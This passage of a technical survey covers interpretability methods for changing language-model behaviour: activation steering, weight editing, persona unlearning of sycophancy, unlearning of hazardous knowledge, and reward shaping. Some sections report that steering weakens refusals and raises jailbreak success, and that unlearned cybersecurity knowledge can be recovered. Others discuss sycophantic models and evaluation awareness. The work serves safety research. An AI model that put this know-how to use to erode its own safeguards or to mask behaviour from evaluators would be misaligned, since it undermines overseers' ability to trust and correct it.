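Recent work on neurons has revived the case for the more ambitious goal. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the model's design and weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes language-model neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise.

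Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a network directly without first training an SAE to untangle it, which would remove one of the obstacles Nanda and colleagues listed. But describing neurons individually does not explain how thousands of them combine over a long conversation. A harder test would be to predict, from descriptions of the neurons alone, what else changes when a developer suppresses one behaviour.

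## How well can one behaviour be changed by steering activations?

Activation steering uses the interventions from the previous section's experiments to control a model's behaviour. Once a developer has found a direction that affects a behaviour, software can shift the model's activations along it during every answer. This doesn't change the weights, so setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model.

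### Building a steering vector

To make a model validate feelings less often, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same messages, in which one answer validates the user's feelings and the other does not.
2. Run the model on both answers, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for the plain answers from the average for the validating ones.
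3. Try several layers and strengths on a separate set of prompts.
4. Add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes, using a negative strength to weaken the behaviour.

A widely used version is contrastive activation addition, which Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, write as

v = (1/N) Σ [h(p, y₊) − h(p, y₋)]

h → h + αv

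Here p is one of N prompts, y₊ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is one that does not, and α is the steering strength. The choice of layer matters because later layers have to process the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers a model at layer 40, which leaves half of the network to do this.

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for validating answers and (1, 0) for plain ones. The steering vector is then (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1). If later layers use the first number for validation and the second for warmth, subtracting half of this vector lowers both by 0.5, so the model becomes less warm as well as less validating.

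The developer can avoid this by removing the part of the vector that lies along the warmth direction, u = (0, 1):

v − (v · u)u = (1, 1) − 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

Subtracting (1, 0) lowers validation and leaves warmth alone.

Real concepts seldom separate this cleanly, because their directions overlap. If later layers instead read warmth along (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation would leave the vector (0.16, −0.12). This vector still has no effect on warmth, but it changes validation by only 0.16 per unit of strength instead of 1. The developer also has to estimate the warmth direction from examples. If the validating answers in the pairs are longer or more informal than the plain ones, the steering vector will include those differences too.

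### How strength affects the text

Steering has a stronger effect as α grows, but too large a value ruins the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured both effects using pairs of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

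Preference measures which answer the model is more likely to write, and utility measures how likely it is to write either of these sensible answers. In a made-up example, steering lowers P₊ from 0.02 to 0.004 and P₋ from 0.01 to 0.0005. Preference rises from 0.69 to 2.08 because the favourable review is now eight times as likely as the other, up from twice as likely. But the total probability of a sensible review falls from 3% to 0.45%.

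Preference rose roughly in a straight line as Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength α from low values, then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and declined in both directions. Their explanation is that activations normally stay within a limited region of the space, and later layers have learned to handle only that region. A small step changes the model's preference, but a large one moves the activation to where later layers cannot process it reliably. Curves based on this idea fitted the measurements closely, although other explanations might produce similar curves.

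Fine-tuning showed the same pattern when Xu and colleagues scaled the weight changes up or down. Steering is itself a small change to the model, which makes the similarity less surprising. It changes a layer's output from Wh + b to Wh + (b + αv), where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, the rank-64 adapter described earlier has 524,288, and the full matrix has about 16.8 million. The vector adds the same amount whatever the input, while the effect of a change to W depends on the activation the layer receives.

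### Steering against prompting

Using their benchmark, SteerScope, Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat prompting without causing worse side effects. SteerScope extends AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers 500 concepts but checks for only two side effects, loss of fluency and straying from the subject. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's measures. SteerScope has 15 measures, 11 of them for side effects, and compares 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning.

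Yang and colleagues used the 2 and 9 billion parameter Gemma 2 models. They gave the methods 72 pairs of answers per concept and tried many strengths wherever a method allowed it. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, trains a steering direction at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the average score for expressing the concept by 1.30 on the scale from 0 to 2. It also worsened the 11 side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their possible range.

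This average depends on how much weight each measure gets. Yang and colleagues recalculated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method was both more effective and less damaging than prompting. When the weights favoured a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that does better than a prompt.

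Methods that compute a direction directly from activations, such as subtracting averages, generally did worse than methods that train the direction based on its effect on the model's output. However, subtracting averages needed few examples to reach most of its full effect, while A-PSR needed many more.

The target behaviour often carried over to other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), but the damage grew. The table shows results for the smaller model, with changes measured on scales from 0 to 2.

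| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Subtracting averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A steering vector made by subtracting average activations had the same effect on the target concept in every language, but it made answers drift off topic more than twice as much in other languages as in English. A developer who checked only for the target behaviour would see no difference between languages.

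SteerScope's task differs from the one in the validation example. Its prompts and training answers insert a concept even where it makes little sense, whereas the developer wants to reduce a habit that already fits the conversation. The two models are also small and date from 2024. Four of the side-effect benchmarks, including the one for general knowledge, compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they could miss damage that appears only when the model writes at length.

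### Longer tasks

In practice, a steered model also has to finish the user's task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with up to six steering methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with the best steering method for each row.

| Test | Unmodified model | Prompting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a formatting rule | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
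| Makes the right first decision about using a tool | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Also completes the follow-up step | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Completes a tool task over several turns | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Change in length of reasoning | 0% | −41.5% | −3.2% |

In the tool tests, the model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or recognise that no available tool can help. The user then supplies what was missing, and the model should make the call. PCA, the method that scored 42.0% on the first decision, uses the direction along which the example activations vary most. Its 1.5-point lead over prompting is small enough to be chance. Even if Cai and colleagues had tested all 3,109 requests in their dataset, the lead would be only slightly more than one standard error. On the follow-up step, PCA scored 16.25%, compared with 24.5% for prompting, possibly because a fixed vector keeps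 pushing towards the same decision after the situation has changed, while a prompt can include instructions for each case.

Cai and colleagues computed the vectors for the formatting rules by comparing the same question with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then steered the model on new questions without the instruction. The vectors worked best for lowercase text. When the rule was to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", all steering methods scored 0% on all three models. Ending with an exact sentence requires different words at different positions, which is hard to achieve by adding the same vector at every token.

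In one model, Llama 3.1, steering also shortened reasoning but greatly reduced accuracy. The strongest steering method cut reasoning length by 22.8%, while accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting cut reasoning length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

Gains in mathematics were less certain. The best steering method raised scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points on problems like those used to make the vectors. The test had 280 problems, and the unmodified Qwen model's score alone has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gains did not transfer reliably to harder competition problems, where some methods improved results and others made them worse.

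### Side effects on safety

A steering vector for a trait unrelated to safety can still weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. Li and colleagues steered six models towards various traits and tested them on harmful requests, some with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of these requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models less safe, as one might expect. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer, which is harder to explain by what the trait means.

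Each vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction explained much of the pattern. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, and chose the version that best controlled refusal. Vectors that pointed against it made the models less safe, and vectors that pointed along it made them safer. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

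In general, the overlap between steering vectors predicts side effects much less well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Overlap explained at most 23% of the effects. Many effects were also asymmetric, which overlap cannot explain because it is the same in either order. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first.

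Li and colleagues may have found a closer relationship because they selected their refusal direction for its effect on the model's behaviour. Like a probe's direction, a vector made by subtracting averages may differ from the direction that later layers use. A direction that steers the model well towards warmth could therefore be a poor guide to whether another vector will reduce it.

A steering vector taken from a fine-tuned model can also transfer changes the developer didn't intend. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. They computed the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models, then added it to the original. The steered model complied with harmful requests in all 16 categories they tested. The effect increased with steering strength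 at first, then declined as the text became incoherent. These tests measure only compliance with harmful requests, whereas earlier studies of emergent misalignment also found unprompted malice. Still, the results suggest that a vector taken from a model fine-tuned to validate less could also introduce other changes from that training.

### Ordinary checks can miss the damage

Developers can easily overlook such side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours under unusual conditions. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests.

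One method removes the shared part of a vector, much as in the two-number example. It computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, and removes the part of the first that lies along the second. It then removes what remains from the model's activations. On Llama 3.1, the share of difficult harmless requests that the model answered rose from 43% to 100%. General knowledge barely changed, and the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. But when the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

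All five methods Goyal and Daumé tested made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, though to varying degrees. In one model, disguised harmful requests produced activations close to those for harmless requests, so steering the model to answer harmless requests could make it answer the disguised ones too. Removing the shared part protected refusal only where the examples of justified refusals represented the requests well.

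The same weakness appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied document that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models relied on the document more often and could still answer from memory when there was none, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more easily. For the validation example, this means testing warmth in difficult conversations as well as in short, typical ones.

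### Removing a known side effect

Developers can repair a vector if they know which side effect to look for. Li and Kasneci took vectors for three traits and searched for a single direction r to remove from each:

v* = v − (r · v)r

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, adjusted r by gradient descent to restore refusal of harmful requests, rather than assuming it was the known refusal direction. They set separate limits on changes to the steering effect and on refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven test settings, most of which used jailbreaks.

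| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction helped only modestly, but removing the learned direction restored most of the lost safety and made both Qwen models safer than they had been without steering. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. The repaired vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model.

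The limits were essential for keeping false refusals down. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 15 percentage points, and dropping both limits raised them by 52. On the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one made the model slightly safer but cut the steering effect by more than half.

This is good evidence that a vector's harm to safety can be largely separate from its benefit. However, for their main tests, Li and Kasneci chose traits that respond especially well to steering, and they knew which side effect to repair. A developer could try the same approach to prevent a loss of warmth, but would need prompts that reveal the loss and a way to measure it during the search. The repair would not cover side effects that nobody had thought to include.

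### What steering is good for

Steering still has practical advantages over prompting. A developer who wants the model to validate feelings in 10% of answers instead of 30% can try a range of steering strengths. Steering can also produce stronger effects than prompting if the developer accepts more damage. It needs no retraining and takes up no space in the conversation. At low strengths, some vectors improved the model's scores on other abilities in Yang and colleagues' tests. Reversing the vectors removed those gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on the vectors' direction and didn't come just from disturbing the model slightly.

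Steering is also useful for research because it changes one thing at a time. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computes a vector from some of 100 test items and applies it to the rest at several strengths. The model always picks its most likely token, so differences between its answers come from the vector, not random sampling. A run at zero strength checks whether the software itself has changed the answers. This design can test whether a direction causes a behaviour even if steering would be a poor way to control that behaviour in a product.

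In some experiments, a prompt would confound the result. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may make it think about tests, whereas subtracting a direction for test awareness from its activations leaves the prompt unchanged. But steering does not always have the larger effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tracks how often a model produces a marker linked to recognising an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, a larger reduction than steering vectors achieved. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, so the effect of prompting depended heavily on the wording.

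### Building steerable concepts into a model

Most steering methods have to estimate a concept's direction after training. The company Guide Labs instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, in which the directions are part of the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built an automated system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then added a module just before the model's output layer that rebuilds the activation as

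h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u + ε

Each K is the direction for a labelled concept, and each k is how active that concept is. The term u covers concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Training rewards the model for recognising the labelled concepts and for keeping u separate from them. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix to score every token, so each concept's contribution to a score is an exact term in a sum.

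To strengthen a concept, the software adds its direction to the activations in several layers. Directions of the same length can have very different effects on the output, so Madsen and colleagues set the strength for each one as

strength = chosen effect / largest effect of the direction on any token's score

Suppressing a concept takes more care. Suppose a direction for publishing adds 2 to the score for "publisher" and subtracts 1 from the score for "problem". Subtracting that direction lowers the score for "publisher" by 2 but raises the score for "problem" by 1. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting a real publishing concept promoted unrelated words, including "problem" and "breakpoints". Their method therefore lowers only the scores that the concept would have raised. It also pushes the earlier activations away from the concept.

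These additions reduce the model's ability only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The concept module accounts for 4% of its parameters. In smaller models trained with different amounts of computation, the loss in performance did not grow with scale, and the models became better at recognising the labelled concepts.

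Built-in directions remove one source of error, since nobody has to estimate them from pairs of answers, but steering with them could still have side effects. A model of this size almost certainly has fewer than 33,000 dimensions, so some concept directions must overlap. The exact sum describes only the final step, but steering also changes earlier layers, whose effects on one another are harder to predict. The developer in the example would also have to train a model this way from the start, with "validating feelings" labelled as a separate concept from sympathy.

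## Can a behaviour be edited or erased in the weights?

Steering works only while the software adds the vector, so anyone who runs their own copy of an open model can switch it off. A change to the weights is in every copy of the edited model. The best-known methods for editing weights came from research on correcting single facts, and it is less clear how well they work on behaviours such as validating feelings.

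### A layer as a store of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one layer. In their example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". They propose that an MLP in a middle layer recalls this fact at the last token of "Space Needle". The first half of the MLP turns the activation into a list of numbers k, which works as a key. The second half multiplies k by a matrix W, and the result, Wk, is the value stored under that key. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token.

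Meng and colleagues found the layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. The first run uses the normal sentence, and the software saves every activation.
2. The second run adds random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so the model usually gets the fact wrong.
3. The third run keeps the noise but restores one saved activation. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activation matters for recalling the fact.

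Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It averages the key over about 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" but leaves its predictions after "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. The edited matrix is

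W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is a matrix, computed from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, that records which directions keys usually take. Of all the matrices that turn k into exactly v, the edited weight matrix changes the values of the existing keys least, measured by squared error.

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The formula then gives a matrix W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

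| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with it by 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key at right angles keeps its value, but the overlapping key receives 60% of the change. In general, the value of any other key q changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

so side effects grow with the overlap between the keys.

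C reduces this problem for common keys but can make it worse for rare ones. Suppose the second direction is much more common in text, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the developer edits the key (0.6, 0.8). The common key (0, 1) then receives 21% of the change, compared with 80% if C were the identity, while the rare key (1, 0) receives 139%, compared with 60%. A developer who checks the edit only against well-known facts could miss this damage.

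Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT changes many facts in one batch and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit removes the part of each change that would affect keys the developer wants to protect. In the two-number example, if (0, 1) is protected, an edit's effect can depend only on the first number of a key. AlphaEdit works as long as the protected keys leave some directions mostly unused.

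### Does tracing find the right place to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all rely on assumptions about where models store facts, so this finding is a problem for all three.

The structure of a transformer may explain this. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh an answer that came from another. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was in the edited layer.

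A successful edit is weak evidence that the old fact is gone. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, so an edit to one layer may add a stronger answer and leave the old one in place.

### How well do edited facts hold up?

Reported success rates in early tests were close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited three models to correct wrong answers they had given, then tested each edit in two ways. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

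| Method | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

The average across all three models and every method fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. It fell almost as far on an older set of questions, so the drop comes mainly from how researchers had tested edits.

The usual test supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model writes its answer. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The test also gives partial credit for each correct token. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, it scores 80% on this test but writes the whole answer correctly on its own only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

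The usual test also cuts off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. This hid a serious fault in GRACE and WISE, which store edited facts in new parameters. Models edited with them often gave the right answer and then continued with false information. GRACE was also sensitive to the prompt. Adding instructions before the question, with the rest of the usual test unchanged, lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%.

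These results come from single edits, which had only minor effects on unrelated facts. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10%. The formula for side effects suggests one reason. If each edit overlaps with an unrelated key by 0.05, one edit shifts that key's value by 5% of a full change. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, 1,000 of them add up to about 0.05 × √1000, or 158% of a full change. Later edits can damage earlier ones in the same way.

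Successfully editing one fact may not update the facts that depend on it. If a developer teaches a model that a vaccine called Kostaive prevents COVID-19, the model should also conclude that the vaccine prevents a disease that can cause respiratory failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, tested Qwen3-8B on questions that require this kind of reasoning. After editing with ROME, the model gave the edited fact correctly 98% of the time but scored 23.9% on the related questions, compared with 25.0% before editing. After editing with AlphaEdit, it scored 23.5% on the related questions.

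Chen and colleagues' own method uses many practice edits to train a separate network to adjust a model's weights for new edits. This raised the score on related questions to 47.9%, or to 88.8% when the practice edits included examples from the same benchmark. The difference suggests that the network learns how to handle the kinds of questions it has practised on more than what follows from a fact in general.

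On this evidence, weight editing can correct a few isolated facts if the developer checks complete answers, but it is a poor way to keep a model up to date. ROME's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is also uncertain. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on two of the three models.

### Why flattery is harder to edit than a capital city

A fact such as the capital of Poland suits ROME because it has a subject, which supplies the key, and a short answer, which supplies the value. Flattery has no single subject to supply a key and no short answer to supply a value, because a model can flatter a user about a poem, a business plan or a mathematical proof, and can word the flattery in many ways.

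An edit that applied to every key would have to add roughly the same vector for every input, as a steering vector does, and would likewise change warmth along with flattery. To change a disposition in the weights, researchers therefore usually train on many examples and use interpretability to decide what the training should change.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this with five personas, including a sycophantic one, in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. They wanted a model that could still describe flattery but would not flatter users, even when the system prompt asks for unconditional agreement with them. They wrote a desirable counterpart for each persona, and the sycophant's counterpart is honest and supportive.

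Existing unlearning methods can fail in two opposite ways. In a test with a rude persona, one method made Llama 3.1 less likely to reproduce its original rude answers, but the model wrote different rude answers instead. The score for suppressing the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Another method, gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the unwanted answers, scored 73.7, but the model had almost stopped producing readable text. That score covered only the 19 of 250 answers that the judge could assess.

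Li and colleagues' method, PACE, starts from 400 pairs of answers to the same questions, one from the target persona and one from its counterpart. Subtracting the average activations gives a direction for the persona, as in steering. PACE then trains the weights to change the model's activation just before it begins to answer. The first part of its loss is

max(0, s − s′ + m)

Here s is how far the activation points along the persona direction when the prompt asks for the target persona, s′ is the same measure for the counterpart prompt in the original model, and m is a safety margin. If s is 5, s′ is 1 and m is 1, the loss is 5, and it reaches zero once s has fallen to 0. Training then stops reducing s, which limits unnecessary damage.

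The second part trains everything in the activation except the persona direction to point the same way as it would under the counterpart prompt, so that the model has a sensible answer to give instead. Both parts were necessary in a test on Gemma 4, where the first alone gave a suppression score of 18.3, the second alone 14.9, and the two together 59.2.

The table shows the main results for sycophancy. A suppression score of 0 means flattery dominated the answers, and 100 means the judge found none. General ability is the average of four standard tests.

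| Model | Suppression | Quality of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3.6 → 100.0 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.5 → 79.6 | 78.5 → 95.8 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.2 → 77.9 | 78.9 → 93.5 | 74.0 → 71.6 |

All three models could still act as the honest and supportive counterpart about as well as before. PACE's main advantage over older methods was consistency. The older method NPO suppressed sycophancy almost completely in Llama and reduced general ability less than PACE did, but it had no effect on Gemma.

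Removing other personas did more damage to the models. General ability fell by up to 5.7 points, and suppressing the persona that invents facts lowered the quality of answers in two of the three models. Suppression also weakened when another model tried to bring back the sycophantic persona in Llama. After five successive attempts, the score for the most sycophantic answers fell from 99.5 with ordinary prompts to 75.5. It stayed above 94 in ordinary five-turn conversations.

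The approach may appeal to the developer who wants less validation, because the counterpart could be an assistant that is warm but does not tell users that their feelings are valid. However, Li and colleagues mainly test whether a prompt can bring out a persona, and the developer's problem is a habit that appears without such a prompt. These tests also cover only prompts and conversations, so they do not show whether the change would survive further training.

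### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Research on editing or erasing behaviour in the weights has focused mostly on dangerous knowledge, which unlearning is supposed to remove so that a finished model is safe to release. Researchers usually judge success by a low score on questions about the subject, but a model can score badly on questions whose answers it still holds. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes existing methods as too coarse, because they damage related knowledge and general abilities, and too shallow, because the knowledge they target can often come back.

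In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell whether information has been removed from a model or only hidden. They gave a tester some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost and checked whether this helped to recover other facts that nobody could guess from the first. The other facts should have stayed lost if the information had left the weights, but accuracy on them returned to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on later work.

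That later work is the neuron study by Shone and Dunlap, which looked inside models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. According to the news report, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. On most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability. Some right answers may rank first just because their wording is more natural, so this could slightly overstate what the models still know.

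The study found that the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some, including methods that looked highly successful on the ordinary test, made text about cybersecurity work like a trigger that disrupts the model's calculations. With others, including gradient ascent, the model still seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers, but the last layers suppressed it. In several models, a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons accounted for part of the suppression.

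In a large model, researchers have to infer what remains. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to check directly. Each had two layers and learned to recognise combinations of inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The weights of the first layer show which combinations the network knows. Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one combination in three ways, tuning each method so that the networks could no longer recognise it but still recognised the others:

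- Gradient ascent raised the loss on examples of the combination.
- Task vectors worked by subtraction. The researchers trained a copy of the network to recognise the combination better, then subtracted the resulting change in the weights from the original.
- Distillation trained a student network to imitate the original on all the other combinations.

They compared the weights for the forgotten combination before and after, using a distance that is 0 for weights pointing the same way and 1 for weights at right angles. They also trained the networks further on only other combinations.

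| Method | Distance from original weights | Networks that relearned the combination from unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% |
| Task vectors | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0% |

The first two methods barely changed the weights, so the networks still had the knowledge but had stopped showing it. When the combination came back, the weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction from their movement during unlearning. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the combination returns because combinations share features, so training on one restores features that another needs. All the networks could relearn the combination from direct examples, but the distilled ones took longer. It is uncertain how far results from two-layer networks apply to language models.

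Larger models show a similar pattern. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on three models, the methods that looked best before further training let the most knowledge return afterwards. In the most extreme case, a model whose score had dropped nearly to chance gained 28 percentage points. With some methods, almost no knowledge returned, but only because they had changed almost nothing. A low score after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to whether the change will last.

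*Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2025 ICML conference paper, found that how researchers choose which parts of the model to train also strongly affects how well unlearning lasts. It separates methods that choose parts mainly by whether they preserve the model's output from other ways of locating a mechanism. Causal tracing belongs to the first group because it looks for activations that restore the right answer. Finding the mechanism could therefore help a change last, even though tracing is a poor guide to which layer gives the best immediate result.

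Distillation may remove knowledge more dependably, as it did in the small networks. The UNDO method first applies unlearning, then trains a student model on the resulting model's outputs. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, the strongest version of UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation of retraining and needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data. That comparison comes from artificial language and arithmetic tasks, though UNDO also made unlearning more robust on questions about weapons.

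Even 60% of the compute needed to retrain a model is far more than an edit or a short round of fine-tuning takes. The main alternatives are to filter the data before pretraining or to give dangerous knowledge its own part of the network during training. Anthropic reports that deleting that part made the knowledge about as hard to relearn as filtering did, whereas unlearning after training did not.

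A developer who wants to stop a model validating feelings may not need to erase the habit from the weights. If only the developer can train the model, a suppressed habit does no harm until the next round of training, and the developer can test for it then. With an open model, other people who don't know about the habit could bring it back by accident when they train the model on new data.

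## Can interpretability control what a model learns from its data?

A developer can also keep the examples that teach a habit and try to stop the model from learning it, by inducing the habit temporarily during training. For example, if an instruction in the prompt already makes the model validate feelings, the weights need little change to produce validation. The developer then removes the instruction, and the model should keep everything it learned except the habit.

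Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept. They say it can be done with prompts, steering vectors, reward changes or data filtering, and that interpretability tools help find the concepts that need it.

### Taking one trait out of the reward

In the ideal solution for reward-based training, the reward r multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β). If the reward combines separate scores c₁, c₂ and so on for different traits, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

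log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) × [log c₁(x, y) + log c₂(x, y) + …] + K(x)

K(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To remove the incentive for one trait, the developer subtracts its score from the reward, which is known as reward shaping:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here s estimates the logarithm of that trait's score, for example with a probe or an SAE feature, and λ sets how much of this estimate to subtract. If the estimate is accurate and λ is 1, the trait's term disappears from the sum.

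Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model validates feelings in 30% of its answers, β is 1, and validation adds 1.1 to the reward of an otherwise equal answer.

| λ | Reward advantage of validating | Answers that validate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | −1.1 | 12% |

Completely removing the incentive leaves the habit at its starting rate. To reduce the habit below that rate, the developer has to penalise it. If the probe for validation also responds to warmth, subtracting the probe's score penalises warmth too.

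A prompt changes the other term in the sum, the starting probability. Suppose 60% of the training answers validate feelings, but the model does so only 30% of the time. Training then has to multiply the model's odds of validating by 3.5, from 0.43 to 1.5. If a prompt makes the model validate 60% of the time during training, its odds already match the data, so it has nothing to learn about validation. When the prompt is removed after training, the model goes back to 30%. The method relies on whatever else the model learned carrying over to conversations without the prompt.

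### Inoculation prompting

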